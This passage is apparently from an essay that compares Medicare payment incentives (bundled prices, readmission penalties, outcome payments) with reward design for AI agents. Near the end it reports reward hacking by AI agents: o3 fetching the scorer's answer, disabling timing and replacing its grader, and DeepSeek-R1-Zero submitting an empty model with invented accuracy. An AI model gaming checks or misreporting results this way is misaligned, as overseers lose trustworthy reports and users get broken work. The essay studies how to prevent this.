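| Fixed step reward | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Fading step reward | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

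The fixed step reward tripled the number of tool calls, and 44 percent of attempts hit a limit before the agent finished. The agent's average score for choosing shots was close to the 0.478 it would get by selecting every shot on offer. Step scores kept rising after the 30th training update, while final scores fell.

This was overprovision even though the judge did not reward activity alone. But its penalty for repetition applied only when the agent ran the same command three turns in a row, got matching output and had no need to repeat it. An agent could avoid the penalty by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

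The scoring rules may also explain why the agent put off finishing. Suppose that in turn 30, four of eight attempts look at something new and score +1, while the other four save their answer, which the judge treats as routine and scores 0. The turn advantages are about +0.94 for looking and −0.94 for saving, which a weight of 0.5 reduces to +0.47 and −0.47. The final score favors saving, since an attempt without an answer gets nothing, but the agent collects another reward each turn it looks at something new.

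The fading reward kept much of the benefit. The agent viewed an average of 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 under the outcome reward alone, and usually finished. Nursing homes cut therapy as soon as Medicare stopped paying for it, but this agent kept viewing images for the 20 updates after the reward ended. A facility saves money by cutting therapy, whereas the agent's remaining reward did not penalize extra viewing. The habit did not always help when trimming shots, where the agent took 54 turns and scored 0.348, while the version trained only on outcomes took 38 turns and scored 0.356.

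The researchers trained each version only once, so the fading reward's small lead over the outcome reward could be partly luck. They also chose when to fade the reward after seeing the fixed version deteriorate. A developer with a different task would have to find the right moment again, and could miss it by watching only the step scores, which kept improving in this study.

### Why the longest task still gained

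Fine Cut improved under both step rewards, and it accounts for most of the fading reward's overall lead. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because long attempts mix good and bad turns. The judge labeled every turn in one set of the untrained model's attempts. In Fine Cut, 17 percent of turns were good, 36 percent were bad, and the rest were neutral. When the agent was choosing shots, 55 percent of turns were good and 9 percent were bad.

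GRPO therefore reinforces many bad turns along with the good ones in a successful Fine Cut attempt, while step scores can separate the two. This fits the argument that step labels matter most when the final score is a noisy guide. But the evidence is partly circular, because the same judge labeled the turns and supplied the step rewards.

The number of turns suggests another explanation. The fixed step reward raised the average from 22 turns to 70 for choosing shots and from 22 to 85 for trimming. In Fine Cut, the untrained model already took 87 turns, and training with the fixed reward left it at 85. Because the agent was already close to the 100-turn limit, the step reward could not make its attempts much longer, but it could still improve what the agent did in them.

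### Judges that give good scores to bad work

An agent can also exploit a process reward model's mistakes without any further training. Qiu and colleagues tested this with beam search, which generates several possible next steps, keeps the ones that the reward model scores highest, and continues from those. A wider search gives the agent more chances to find both the right answer and wrong steps that the reward model scores highly. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model built for mathematics, accuracy on a data-analysis benchmark went from 33.6 to 30.9 and then 32.4 percent as the search widened. With the researchers' own reward model, which runs code to check each step, accuracy rose from 35.3 to 38.9 percent.

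The same thing happened when a judge only chose among finished attempts. With a smaller mathematics judge, accuracy fell from 29.6 percent with four attempts to choose from to 24.0 percent with sixteen. Lightman and colleagues' judge had done well at this kind of selection, but it was judging mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

Reward can rise while accuracy falls even without a step judge. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book also lists "tool-call spamming" among the problems of an agent trained without rewards for its behavior. An agent can therefore do too much even when nobody rewards the individual acts, if extra acts are not penalized.

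Step rewards can also work without this kind of decline. When Qiu and colleagues used their judge in reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 78.7 percent on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8 percent on another, better than with outcome rewards alone. They calculated the reward for an attempt as

0.5 × final result + 0.5 × average step score

Averaging the step scores matters because a sum rewards every added step, as fee-for-service payment does, while an average gives the agent no reason to add a step that is worse than the others. Suppose an attempt has ten steps that score 0.8 each, and the agent adds ten unnecessary steps that score 0.5 each. The sum rises from 8 to 13, but the average falls from 0.8 to 0.65. The researchers also replaced the judge's score for the last step with the actual result whenever the two disagreed, so the agent could not gain by persuading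 the judge that a wrong answer was right. The higher accuracy shows that padding did not overwhelm the task as it did in the video experiment, though some padding may have remained.

### Small units or unchecked value

The simplest explanation for the health-care cases is that Medicare rewarded acts without checking whether each patient needed them. It counted therapy minutes, paid for doses and measured when patients got antibiotics. Paying for small units of care made this possible but did not require it. Medicare could have asked for evidence that a patient was still improving before paying for more therapy.

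The video experiment shows that checking each act may not be enough. The judge scored each turn on whether it produced something new and relevant, not on whether the agent already had enough information to finish. If an agent has seen all 30 candidate shots and made the right choice, another close look may reveal a new detail, but it cannot improve the answer. The value of a step depends on what the agent has already done and how many turns it has left, and a judge that scores each step in isolation will tend to account for neither. Similarly, a doctor can justify each of five scans separately even when the first two were enough for a diagnosis.

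Paying for larger units of care does not remove the problem either. A hospital that receives one price per stay can gain by admitting patients who could have stayed at home. After 2011, dialysis clinics no longer profited from extra epoetin, but Medicare still paid them for each session. Providers tend to overprovide whatever unit earns them more than it costs. Extra steps don't reduce an AI agent's reward unless the developer penalizes them, so even a small reward for each step can encourage too many.

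Finer feedback does not always produce more activity, either. For the video agent, the behavior that the feedback favored mattered more than how often the feedback came. Zhao and colleagues also trained the agent one token at a time, to imitate a copy of itself that had received advice on each turn. The agent became hasty. It averaged 12 turns, looked at no images in 35 percent of its attempts, and scored 0.044.

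A developer could discourage unnecessary steps by penalizing every step, but the penalty also discourages useful steps, like the security check in the checkout example. A penalty large enough to stop the video agent from viewing its hundredth frame could also stop it from viewing a frame it needs.

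## Savings and skimping when one price covers the episode

When a payer replaces separate fees with one price, extra care adds to a provider's costs without bringing in more money, so providers do less. Some of the care they drop was waste. But they may also skimp, which means doing less than the case needs on anything the reward does not measure. A hospital skimps, for example, if it sends a patient home with a fever to save the cost of another night. The bill goes down in either case, so spending figures alone do not show whether providers cut waste or skimped.

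Ellis and McGuire's example shows how to tell waste from skimping by comparing the benefit the patient loses with the savings. Cutting the doctor's services from ten to six reduces the patient's benefit by 8 and saves 16, so the four dropped services were waste even though they did the patient some good. Cutting from six to two reduces the benefit by another 24 and again saves 16, so the second cut is skimping. If a study finds no harm at all, the missing care was probably waste. If it finds a little harm, whether the care was waste depends on how that harm compares with the savings.

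### The 1983 reform, before and after

DRG prices gave hospitals a reason to shorten stays. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institution, and the University of California, Los Angeles, studied what happened to patients. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) describes their sample of 16,758 Medicare patients at 300 hospitals in five states. Half entered the hospital in 1981 or 1982, before the reform, and half in 1985 or 1986. All had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a hip fracture or a stroke. These conditions have high death rates, so dangerous cuts in care would probably show up in the figures. The researchers adjusted the results for how sick patients were on arrival, and physicians reviewed the quality of their treatment.

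*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) found that hospital stays became 24 percent shorter among 14,012 of these patients. Deaths in the hospital fell from 16.1 to 12.6 percent, but that figure overstates the improvement, since a patient who leaves sooner is more likely to die somewhere else. Deaths within a fixed time of admission are a better measure. The adjusted death rate was 1.1 percentage points lower at 30 days and almost the same at 180 days (29.6 percent before the reform and 29.0 percent after). Treatment in the hospital improved for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, and did not change significantly for pneumonia and hip fractures.

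One result did get worse. The share of patients who left the hospital in unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 percent, from roughly one in seven to one in six. The number who went home unstable rose by 43 percent, which probably meant more work for their families. Among patients who had come from home, 4 percent more went somewhere other than home afterward, and another 1 percent had long stays in nursing homes. Part of the recovery had moved out of the hospital, which saved the hospital money but may not have saved money for anyone else.

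Draper and colleagues report that 16 percent of unstable patients died within 90 days of discharge, compared with 10 percent of stable ones. They point out that overall mortality still fell, but the overall rate is a poor test of this harm. Even if leaving in unstable condition caused the whole six-point gap, discharging another 3 percent of patients in that condition would add only about 0.2 points to the death rate, or two deaths per 1,000 patients. The real effect was probably smaller, because unstable patients were often sicker to begin with. The study could not have detected an effect of either size in the overall rate, since with about 7,000 patients in each period, chance alone could move the 180-day rate by 1.5 points in either direction. The lost quarter of the hospital stay seems to have been waste for most patients, but some of those who left unstable probably needed that care.

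### Why the missing control group matters

Medicare moved almost the whole country to the new prices within about a year, so few hospitals remained on the old system for comparison. Medicine was also improving, which could have hidden any harm from early discharge. For example, if better treatment alone would have cut the 180-day death rate from 29.6 to 27.6 percent, but early discharge raised it by 1.4 points, the result would have been the 29.0 percent that the researchers observed.

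Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation*, tried to rule this out by examining trends over time and comparing groups of patients and hospitals. They concluded that the reform had not affected mortality but had made patients more likely to go home unstable, and that hospital treatment had begun to improve before the reform and kept improving afterward. Studying trends helps separate the reform's effects from slow, steady progress, but is less helpful for separating them from other changes in the same years.

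The new system raised the average price for some hospitals and lowered it for others, so the economist David Cutler could compare their patients' outcomes as a partial substitute for a control group. In *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payment* (1995), he found that where prices fell, a larger share of deaths came in the hospital or shortly after discharge, but mortality a year after discharge was no higher. Some patients apparently died weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would have, which one-year survival rates would not show.

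This finding also fits poorly with Ellis and McGuire's model, in which the size of the fixed payment does not affect the amount of care. A real hospital that loses revenue may have to cut nurses or delay repairs. Cutler's comparison is therefore better evidence about the level of the price than about the switch from paying for costs to paying by the case.

### A lottery among cities

Three decades later, Medicare tested per-episode payment with a proper control group in Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR), the forerunner of CJR-X. In 2015 CMS randomly assigned 75 of 196 metropolitan areas to the program and left the other 121 as controls. It later dropped eight of the 75 because too many operations there already fell under another bundled-payment program.

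In *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement*, Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues analyzed operations from April to mid-September 2016. They compared areas by their original random assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the eight areas that CMS had dropped.

| Result per episode, 2016 | Control areas | Difference in CJR areas | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
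| Patients discharged to an institution | 33.7% | −2.9 points | −4.95 to −0.90 |
| Medicare spending on institutions after discharge | $3,871 | −$307 | −$587 to −$27 |
| Total Medicare spending, before bonuses | $22,872 | −$453 | −$909 to +$3 |
| Total Medicare spending, after bonuses | $22,872 | +$234 | −$214 to +$683 |
| Complications within 90 days | 1.2% | 0.0 points | −0.21 to +0.21 |
| Readmissions within 90 days | 10.1% | 0.0 points | −0.55 to +0.58 |

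Hospitals sent fewer patients to institutions (nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals), and complications and readmissions did not increase. But Medicare paid almost $690 per episode in bonuses, so it may have spent more than it saved. In the first year, a hospital could earn a bonus of up to 5 percent of its target price and could not lose anything.

Without the lottery's control group, a before-and-after study would have badly misled Medicare. In the control areas, the share of these patients discharged to institutions fell from 41.0 percent in 2014 to 33.7 percent two years later, although CJR had changed nothing about how those hospitals were paid. Anyone who looked only at the program's own cities would have credited the program with the whole fall of about ten points there, when it caused only about three.

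CJR's effect on payments grew as hospitals adjusted. Between April and September 2016, it lowered payments to hospitals and other facilities by $541 per episode compared with control areas. A year later the difference was $860. Over the whole period it was $812, or 3.1 percent, before bonuses and penalties. Complication rates fell by about 0.6 percentage points in both CJR and control areas.

Almost all of the savings came from lower nursing and rehabilitation bills after the patient left the hospital. Patients who went to an institution stayed there 1.7 days less than they would have without CJR, while the hospital stay hardly changed. Hospitals had already been paid a fixed price for the stay for thirty years and had little left to cut there, but CJR gave them a new incentive to reduce spending on nursing and rehabilitation.

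### When Medicare began to save money

In 2021 CMS extended the program and began basing target prices on the latest year of bills instead of the latest three. It also began correcting the targets afterward for market trends and added operations without an overnight admission. For planned operations without major complications, the target fell from $24,287 in the program's first year to $20,794 in its seventh, the kind of cut Ellis and McGuire had predicted.

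CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025) estimates that Medicare saved $112.7 million in years six and seven, from October 2021 to the end of 2023. CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR) Model Generates Savings to Medicare* (2025) reports just over 98,000 patients in that period, so Medicare saved about $1,150 per patient. Bills fell by an estimated $975 per episode, and the rest of the savings came from hospitals that missed their targets and had to repay Medicare. Repayments don't change the care patients receive, so only the $975 reflects less care or cheaper care. In the seventh year, about 60 percent of hospitals owed money, and the average repayment rose from $78 to $404 per episode.

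More than half of the fall in bills came from rehabilitation hospitals, which provide more intensive therapy than nursing facilities and charge more for it. Markovitz, Lahiri and colleagues (2025) found in *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model* that CJR cut the share of patients who went first to a rehabilitation hospital by 3.7 percentage points, or about a quarter.

Total bills fell by $1,172 for planned operations but did not fall measurably for patients with a broken hip. Hospitals sent fewer of the hip patients to rehabilitation hospitals, but spending on nursing facilities rose by about as much as this saved. Hospital staff told the evaluators that they had more control over planned operations, because they could prepare patients and arrange help at home weeks in advance. A patient with a broken hip arrives by ambulance and often can't manage at home, so hospitals had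 less waste to cut.

The evaluation found no significant change in deaths, complications, readmissions or emergency visits, but some estimates were less precise than others. For all patients together, the 90 percent range for complications ran from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.1, which leaves little room for serious harm. For hip-fracture patients, the range for deaths ran from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.9, so the evaluation could not quite rule out a serious harm of about one extra death for every 110 patients. Emergency visits may also have risen among patients poor enough to qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, whose bills had fallen the most. That increase could be chance, but these patients are the first group to check for skimping.

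By this time the comparison was weaker than the one the original lottery had created. CMS had limited compulsory participation to the areas with the highest past spending and then excluded some of their hospitals, leaving 29 program areas and 41 control areas. For several measures, including spending on nursing facilities, trends in the two groups had already differed before the program began. The estimated savings are similar to those of earlier years, which makes them more believable, but the exact figures are less reliable than those from 2016.

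These choices also matter for CJR-X, the nationwide version of CJR. CMS had concentrated CJR in expensive areas, where it expected to find more to cut. A hospital that already sends most of its patients home has less waste to remove, and if its target price keeps falling, it may have to choose between losing money and cutting care that patients need. CMS adopted the expansion in July 2026, although it had not expected the evaluation of CJR's final year until late 2026. Hospitals objected to being forced to join (Halleman, 2026, *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient pay raise for 2027*). CMS made no major changes in response, according to HFMA, but it delayed the start by three months, to January 2028. Hospitals in TEAM, a separate program for five kinds of episode, are exempt, according to AHCA/NCAL.

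### Patients outside the program

CJR applied only to patients in traditional Medicare, so a hospital gained nothing under it by sending a patient with private Medicare Advantage coverage straight home. Yet Einav (2020), in *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects*, found that the program changed care for Medicare Advantage patients about as much as it did for patients in traditional Medicare.

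California's hospital records from 2014 to 2017 show the same pattern. *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model* (Kim and Jacobson, 2023) compares hospitals inside and outside the program. It reports that more patients went home from CJR hospitals, whether they had traditional Medicare, Medicare Advantage or no Medicare coverage.

Hospitals probably changed their routines. If they had weighed the payment for each patient separately, the effect should have been much weaker for patients outside the program. A hospital that hires someone to plan recoveries at home, or teaches its surgeons to expect patients to go home, has little reason to run a second system for people with different insurance, and its doctors may not even know who is paying.

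Spillovers of this kind can hide a reform's effect from evaluators. Suppose discharges to institutions fall by three points among both traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage patients. A researcher who uses the Medicare Advantage patients as the control group will find no difference and conclude that the reform had no effect. The lottery avoided this problem because its control patients were in other cities. J-PAL's *The Spillover Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform* recommends counting the effects on other insurers' patients when judging a policy.

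Harm can spread too, perhaps by a different route. In *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) studied a regional payment reform in England's National Health Service. Among emergency patients whom the scheme did not target, and whose doctors were not exposed to its incentives, mortality rose by 0.32 percentage points compared with other regions, or about one extra death for every 310 patients. These doctors had no new habits from the scheme to carry over, so hospitals may instead have moved staff or attention toward the targeted patients, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several duties would predict.

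An AI agent could plausibly carry over habits as CJR hospitals did, because it uses the same model parameters for every task. If a developer penalizes an agent for each step in database repairs, the agent may also learn to skip security checks when it repairs payment code, where steps carry no penalty. Comparing the two kinds of task within one trained model could then show no difference. A better control is a second copy trained on the same tasks without the penalty. Training two copies takes computing time but is far easier than running a lottery among 196 cities.

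### A payment that jumps on one day

Long-term care hospitals treat patients who need to stay for weeks, many of them on ventilators. When Medicare adopted DRG prices, regulators exempted about 40 such hospitals, which could not have survived on a price meant for short stays. The exemption attracted new ones, and there are now more than 400.

In 2002 Medicare began moving these hospitals to a fixed price per stay as well. Officials worried that a hospital might collect the full price and discharge the patient after a few days, so they kept a daily rate for short stays. The full price applied only once a stay reached five-sixths of the typical length for its DRG, most often on day 20. Each rule was sensible, but together they produced a strange payment schedule. *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) calculates its average shape between 2007 and 2012.

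| Day of the stay | Extra payment for that day | Hospital's reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each day before the threshold | about $1,380 | about $1,430 |
| The threshold day | about $13,600 | about $1,430 |
| Each later day | $0 | about $1,430 |

Before the threshold, the payment for each extra day nearly covered its cost, so a hospital lost very little by keeping a patient until the large payment arrived. After that, it lost money on every extra day. The share of stays that ended on a given day jumped from 2 to 9 percent at the threshold and remained high for about another week. The patients who left then were healthier than those who left earlier. They more often went home or to a less intensive facility, and fewer died afterward. Hospitals had apparently been keeping some patients who were already well enough to leave.

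A fixed price thus encouraged hospitals to add days before the threshold and cut days after it. The daily rate was meant for exceptional cases, but under the old payment system 44 percent of stays would have fallen short of the threshold, so the distortion affected ordinary patients.

Einav and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the timing of discharges affected deaths. About 30 percent of these patients die within 90 days of admission, so the researchers should have been able to detect a large effect. They could still have missed a smaller effect at particular hospitals, or harm short of death. If patients did no better with the extra days than without them, most of the manipulation wasted Medicare's money.

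Removing the jump by lowering the fixed payment would save Medicare about $13,000 per admission, or 25 percent, according to the researchers' model. But hospitals would lose so much money that some might close or cut services. A gentler schedule, designed to leave hospitals no worse off, would save Medicare about $2,100 per admission and still raise hospital profits by 5 percent. Medicare and the hospitals can both gain because hospitals would stop spending money on keeping patients longer just to reach the threshold.

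A smoother schedule would still leave open whether patients needed this kind of hospital. *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2023) examines what happened when a long-term care hospital opened in a new area. Most of its patients would otherwise have gone to nursing facilities, which cost much less, and they did no better in the hospital on any outcome the researchers could measure. Medicare could save about $4.6 billion a year by not sending patients to these hospitals.

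*Patient Outcomes After Long-Term Acute Care Hospital Closures* studied the reverse in 8,404 patients who had spent at least four days on a ventilator. When nearby long-term care hospitals closed, spending fell and mortality did not change. But doctors recorded more do-not-resuscitate orders among patients with a breathing tube in the neck. The closures may have changed decisions about how long to continue treatment, which the death rate alone would not show.

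A developer could create the same jump by accident. Suppose it gives an agent full reward only after at least 20 steps, to discourage hasty answers, then deducts reward for each further step to save computing. The agent would have a reason to pad easy tasks up to step 20 and to abandon hard ones soon after. A penalty or bonus that changes gradually would give the agent less reason to stop at one particular step.

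### How long the provider stays responsible

A hospital is more likely to cut waste than needed care if it has to pay for the treatment that a harmful cut leads to, as it does for readmissions under a 90-day price. Suppose keeping a patient one more day costs the hospital $1,000 and lowers the chance of a readmission from 20 to 10 percent. If the readmission would be to a different hospital and billed at $15,000, the extra day saves an average of $1,500 in readmission costs. Keeping the patient therefore leaves the first hospital $500 better off under a 90-day price, but $1,000 worse off under a price per stay, because it doesn't pay for the readmission.

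Suppose the same extra day lowers the chance of a setback only from 12 to 10 percent. It then saves $300 in expected bills, and the hospital will discharge the patient under either rule. Discharge is the right decision if the lower risk is worth less than $700 to the patient, and skimping if it is worth more. Under the 90-day price, the hospital takes into account the bill for a setback but not the harm to the patient.

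This fits the difference between the two reforms. More patients left in unstable condition when hospitals were responsible only for the stay, while readmissions did not rise under CJR. The comparison is not clean, though, because people who choose a knee replacement are much healthier than people who have had a stroke, and Medicare had other penalties for readmissions by 2016. CJR hospitals also had a cheaper substitute for much of the care they cut, since a physical therapist who visits the patient at home can do a good part of what a rehabilitation hospital does. Hospitals have no similar substitute for a night of monitoring when a patient's heart rhythm is still unstable.

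Both reforms could also have caused harm that Medicare's bills do not show. Finkelstein and colleagues note that they could not measure pain, for example. A patient who limps for a year, or whose daughter takes a month off work to help with the stairs, may never generate another claim. The evidence that CJR mostly cut waste is good for deaths, complications and readmissions, but much weaker for how well people recovered.

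When a coding agent's reward shrinks with each step it takes, testing its code only at submission is like setting a price that covers only the hospital stay. If the code fails a week later, someone else has to repair it. The developer could delay part of the reward and reduce it for every failure in the first month, which would give the agent a reason to keep the checks that prevent failures. The agent would still have no reason to write code that the next programmer can understand, unless the problems caused by confusing code also showed up within the month.

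## Rewarding a measured result

Making a hospital pay for later setbacks rewards good results only indirectly. A payer can also measure a result and tie payment directly to it, as Medicare does with readmissions. This is health care's closest match to an outcome reward for an AI agent, and it can fail in two ways.

In the checkout repair, the agent might correct the leap-year rule but leave customers' card numbers exposed. The measured result is then real, but the agent has neglected security, which the tests don't cover. Or it might edit the test for February 29 so that it always passes. The measure then improves, but the checkout still rejects orders. A developer can reduce neglect by testing for more qualities, but this doesn't help if the agent can edit the new tests too, so the developer also has to prevent that.

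### Medicare's penalties for readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. The program began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added other conditions, including hip and knee replacements. For each condition, Medicare calculates a ratio that in simplified form is

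hospital's readmissions ÷ readmissions expected for patients as sick as its own

Suppose 110 of a hospital's heart-failure patients return within 30 days, and Medicare expected 100. The hospital has several ways to bring its ratio down from 1.10 to 1.

| Hospital's response | Readmissions counted | Readmissions expected | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses call patients at home and prevent ten returns | 100 | 100 | Better health |
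| Doctors keep ten returning patients "under observation" | 100 | 100 | Little change, or harm if they needed admission |
| Staff record more of the patients' existing illnesses | 110 | 110 | None |

Observation can mean a night in a hospital bed, but Medicare classes it as outpatient care, so it does not count as a readmission.

*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) covers 3,387 hospitals. Between 2007 and 2015, readmissions fell from 21.5 to 17.8 percent for the conditions that carried penalties, and from 15.3 to 13.1 percent for other conditions. Over the same years, the share of patients with the penalized conditions who returned for observation rose from 2.6 to 4.7 percent. This rise was probably not the main reason readmissions fell, though at 2.1 points it could in principle account for more than half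 of the 3.7-point fall. Observation rose almost as much for other conditions, and hospitals that used it more did not have larger falls in readmissions.

Changes in recorded diagnoses explain more of the fall in readmissions. Around the time the program began to influence hospitals, Medicare's electronic claim form expanded from about ten diagnoses to 25. Even without any gaming by hospitals, patients then looked sicker on paper, which raised the number of expected readmissions. *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) attributes 48 percent of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the penalized conditions to the new form. After a further correction, the remaining fall was no larger than in the study's comparison groups. Either the penalties had no effect, or they reduced readmissions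 everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compares hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives under the program. Comparing hospitals is better suited to detecting an effect than comparing conditions, because hospitals may change their routines for all patients, as they did under CJR. The paper attributes about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties, and also finds fewer deaths after heart attacks. Better care explained about half of the fall in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Both studies imply that the readmission rate exaggerated how much care had improved.

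The most serious dispute concerns deaths. A patient who dies at home is not counted as a readmission, so a hospital can improve its score by turning away someone who needs a bed. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, examined about 8 million hospital stays. After the penalties began, the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose, relative to earlier trends, by 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 points for pneumonia, but did not rise for heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted.

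Turning away patients who needed care could produce that pattern, but it has other possible causes. The researchers found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, which include deaths during the stay, for any of the three conditions. Some patients who would have died in the hospital may instead have died in the weeks after discharge, for example because more dying patients went home or to a hospice. MedPAC also concluded in 2018 that the program had not raised mortality. The evidence for extra deaths is weak, but an increase of 0.25 percentage points, or one more death for every 400 patients, would be easy to miss when the underlying trend is already changing.

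### Paying for controlled blood pressure

In July 2026 Medicare began a broader experiment with payment for results. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) as a ten-year national test that pays organizations a recurring sum to manage patients' chronic conditions using technology. The organizations earn the full amount only if enough patients reach measurable health targets, such as controlled blood pressure.

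ACCESS has four tracks, according to *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* (Barr, 2026). Two cover early and established heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one covers chronic pain, and one covers depression and anxiety. The measures include blood pressure, weight, blood sugar, cholesterol, and questionnaires about pain or mood. Each patient's targets depend on their starting measurements.

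In the first year, an organization receives full payment if at least 50 percent of its patients meet all their required targets. Below that, Medicare reduces the payment in proportion, but by no more than half. If a shortfall of one-fifth reduces the payment by one-fifth, the schedule looks like this:

| Patients who meet all targets | Share of full payment |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% |
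| 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% |

An organization at 40 percent has a strong reason to improve, but one at 10 or 70 percent gains nothing from helping one more patient. The requirement to meet every target has a similar effect for individual patients. If a woman can control her blood pressure but has no realistic chance of reaching her weight target, the organization earns nothing for helping her control it. The threshold will rise each year (Holland & Knight, 2025), which will give organizations just above it a reason to keep improving.

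The definition of success may also let an organization raise its rate without improving patients' results. JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model* describes the rate as the percentage of patients who completed an initial 12-month period and met all their targets. If this excludes patients who leave early, an organization with 100 patients, 45 of whom meet their targets, could reach 50 percent by losing ten of the others. It would forgo further payments for those ten, which limits the incentive to do so.

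Participants also submit the clinical and patient-reported data themselves, according to Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*. Blood pressure varies from hour to hour, so a nurse who gets a reading just above the target can wait ten minutes and measure again. An organization that enrolls people on a day when their pressure is unusually high will see many of them improve without treatment. A doctor who reaches the target by prescribing more drugs may leave an elderly patient dizzy and likely to fall. That doctor is neglecting something the program doesn't measure, not manipulating the measure.

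CMS has some safeguards against these problems. It reduces payment when patients get too many substitute services from other Medicare providers, so an organization cannot collect the money and leave the work to someone else. It may also remove participants with poor results. Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked* adds that CMS will publish each participant's risk-adjusted outcomes and may assign some people to a control group. Publishing outcomes can lead providers to avoid difficult patients, a known problem with report cards on surgeons. A control group would show how many patients improve without the program, but not whether participants had chosen their most favorable readings.

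No patient can complete a 12-month period before July 2027, so it is too early to know whether organizations will exploit these gaps. CMS is expanding the program anyway. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reported the extension in September, two months after the program began.

### Agents that change the test

AI agents have already tampered with the measure instead of improving the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found many examples while testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the function that judged its code with one that always reported success.

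METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference arose partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, where the tasks were also harder.

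The cheating did not come from a misunderstanding. After o3 had planned the graphics-chip trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On the task where METR tried telling the model not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. Even when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. People who tried METR's tasks earned more money for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. They did have other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

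o3 received no reward in these evaluations, so they show a habit that probably came from training. To look for its source, Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models the same multi-step tasks, including analyzing logs, training small models and speeding up code. Each task had an honest solution, but the agent could also reach files that the grader used. Software replayed every command to detect cheating, and the grader separately recalculated the correct answers on hidden data.

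In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Other agents edited the checks or wrote answers that worked only for the cases they could see. The benchmark had harder versions of each task, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat.

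| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning from outcomes. The gap between their cheating rates is the benchmark's best evidence that training on outcome rewards leads models to cheat, although their later training differed in other ways too. Every model cheated more on the harder tasks. Cheating becomes more attractive when doing the task honestly takes more work, much as a hospital has more reason to relabel returning patients when preventing their return is difficult.

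Thaman protected the measure by restricting access to the grader's files, making the checks stricter and verifying each step. This reduced cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, averaged across models and tasks, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8 percent compared with 83.2). METR likewise recommends repairing the scoring program when an agent exploits it, because penalizing detected cheating can teach the agent to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

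Reward hacking persists in some newer models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gave them to seven frontier agents in August. Judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking, and instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The rate is far higher than Thaman's partly because the researchers designed the tasks to encourage reward hacking, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are more prone to it.

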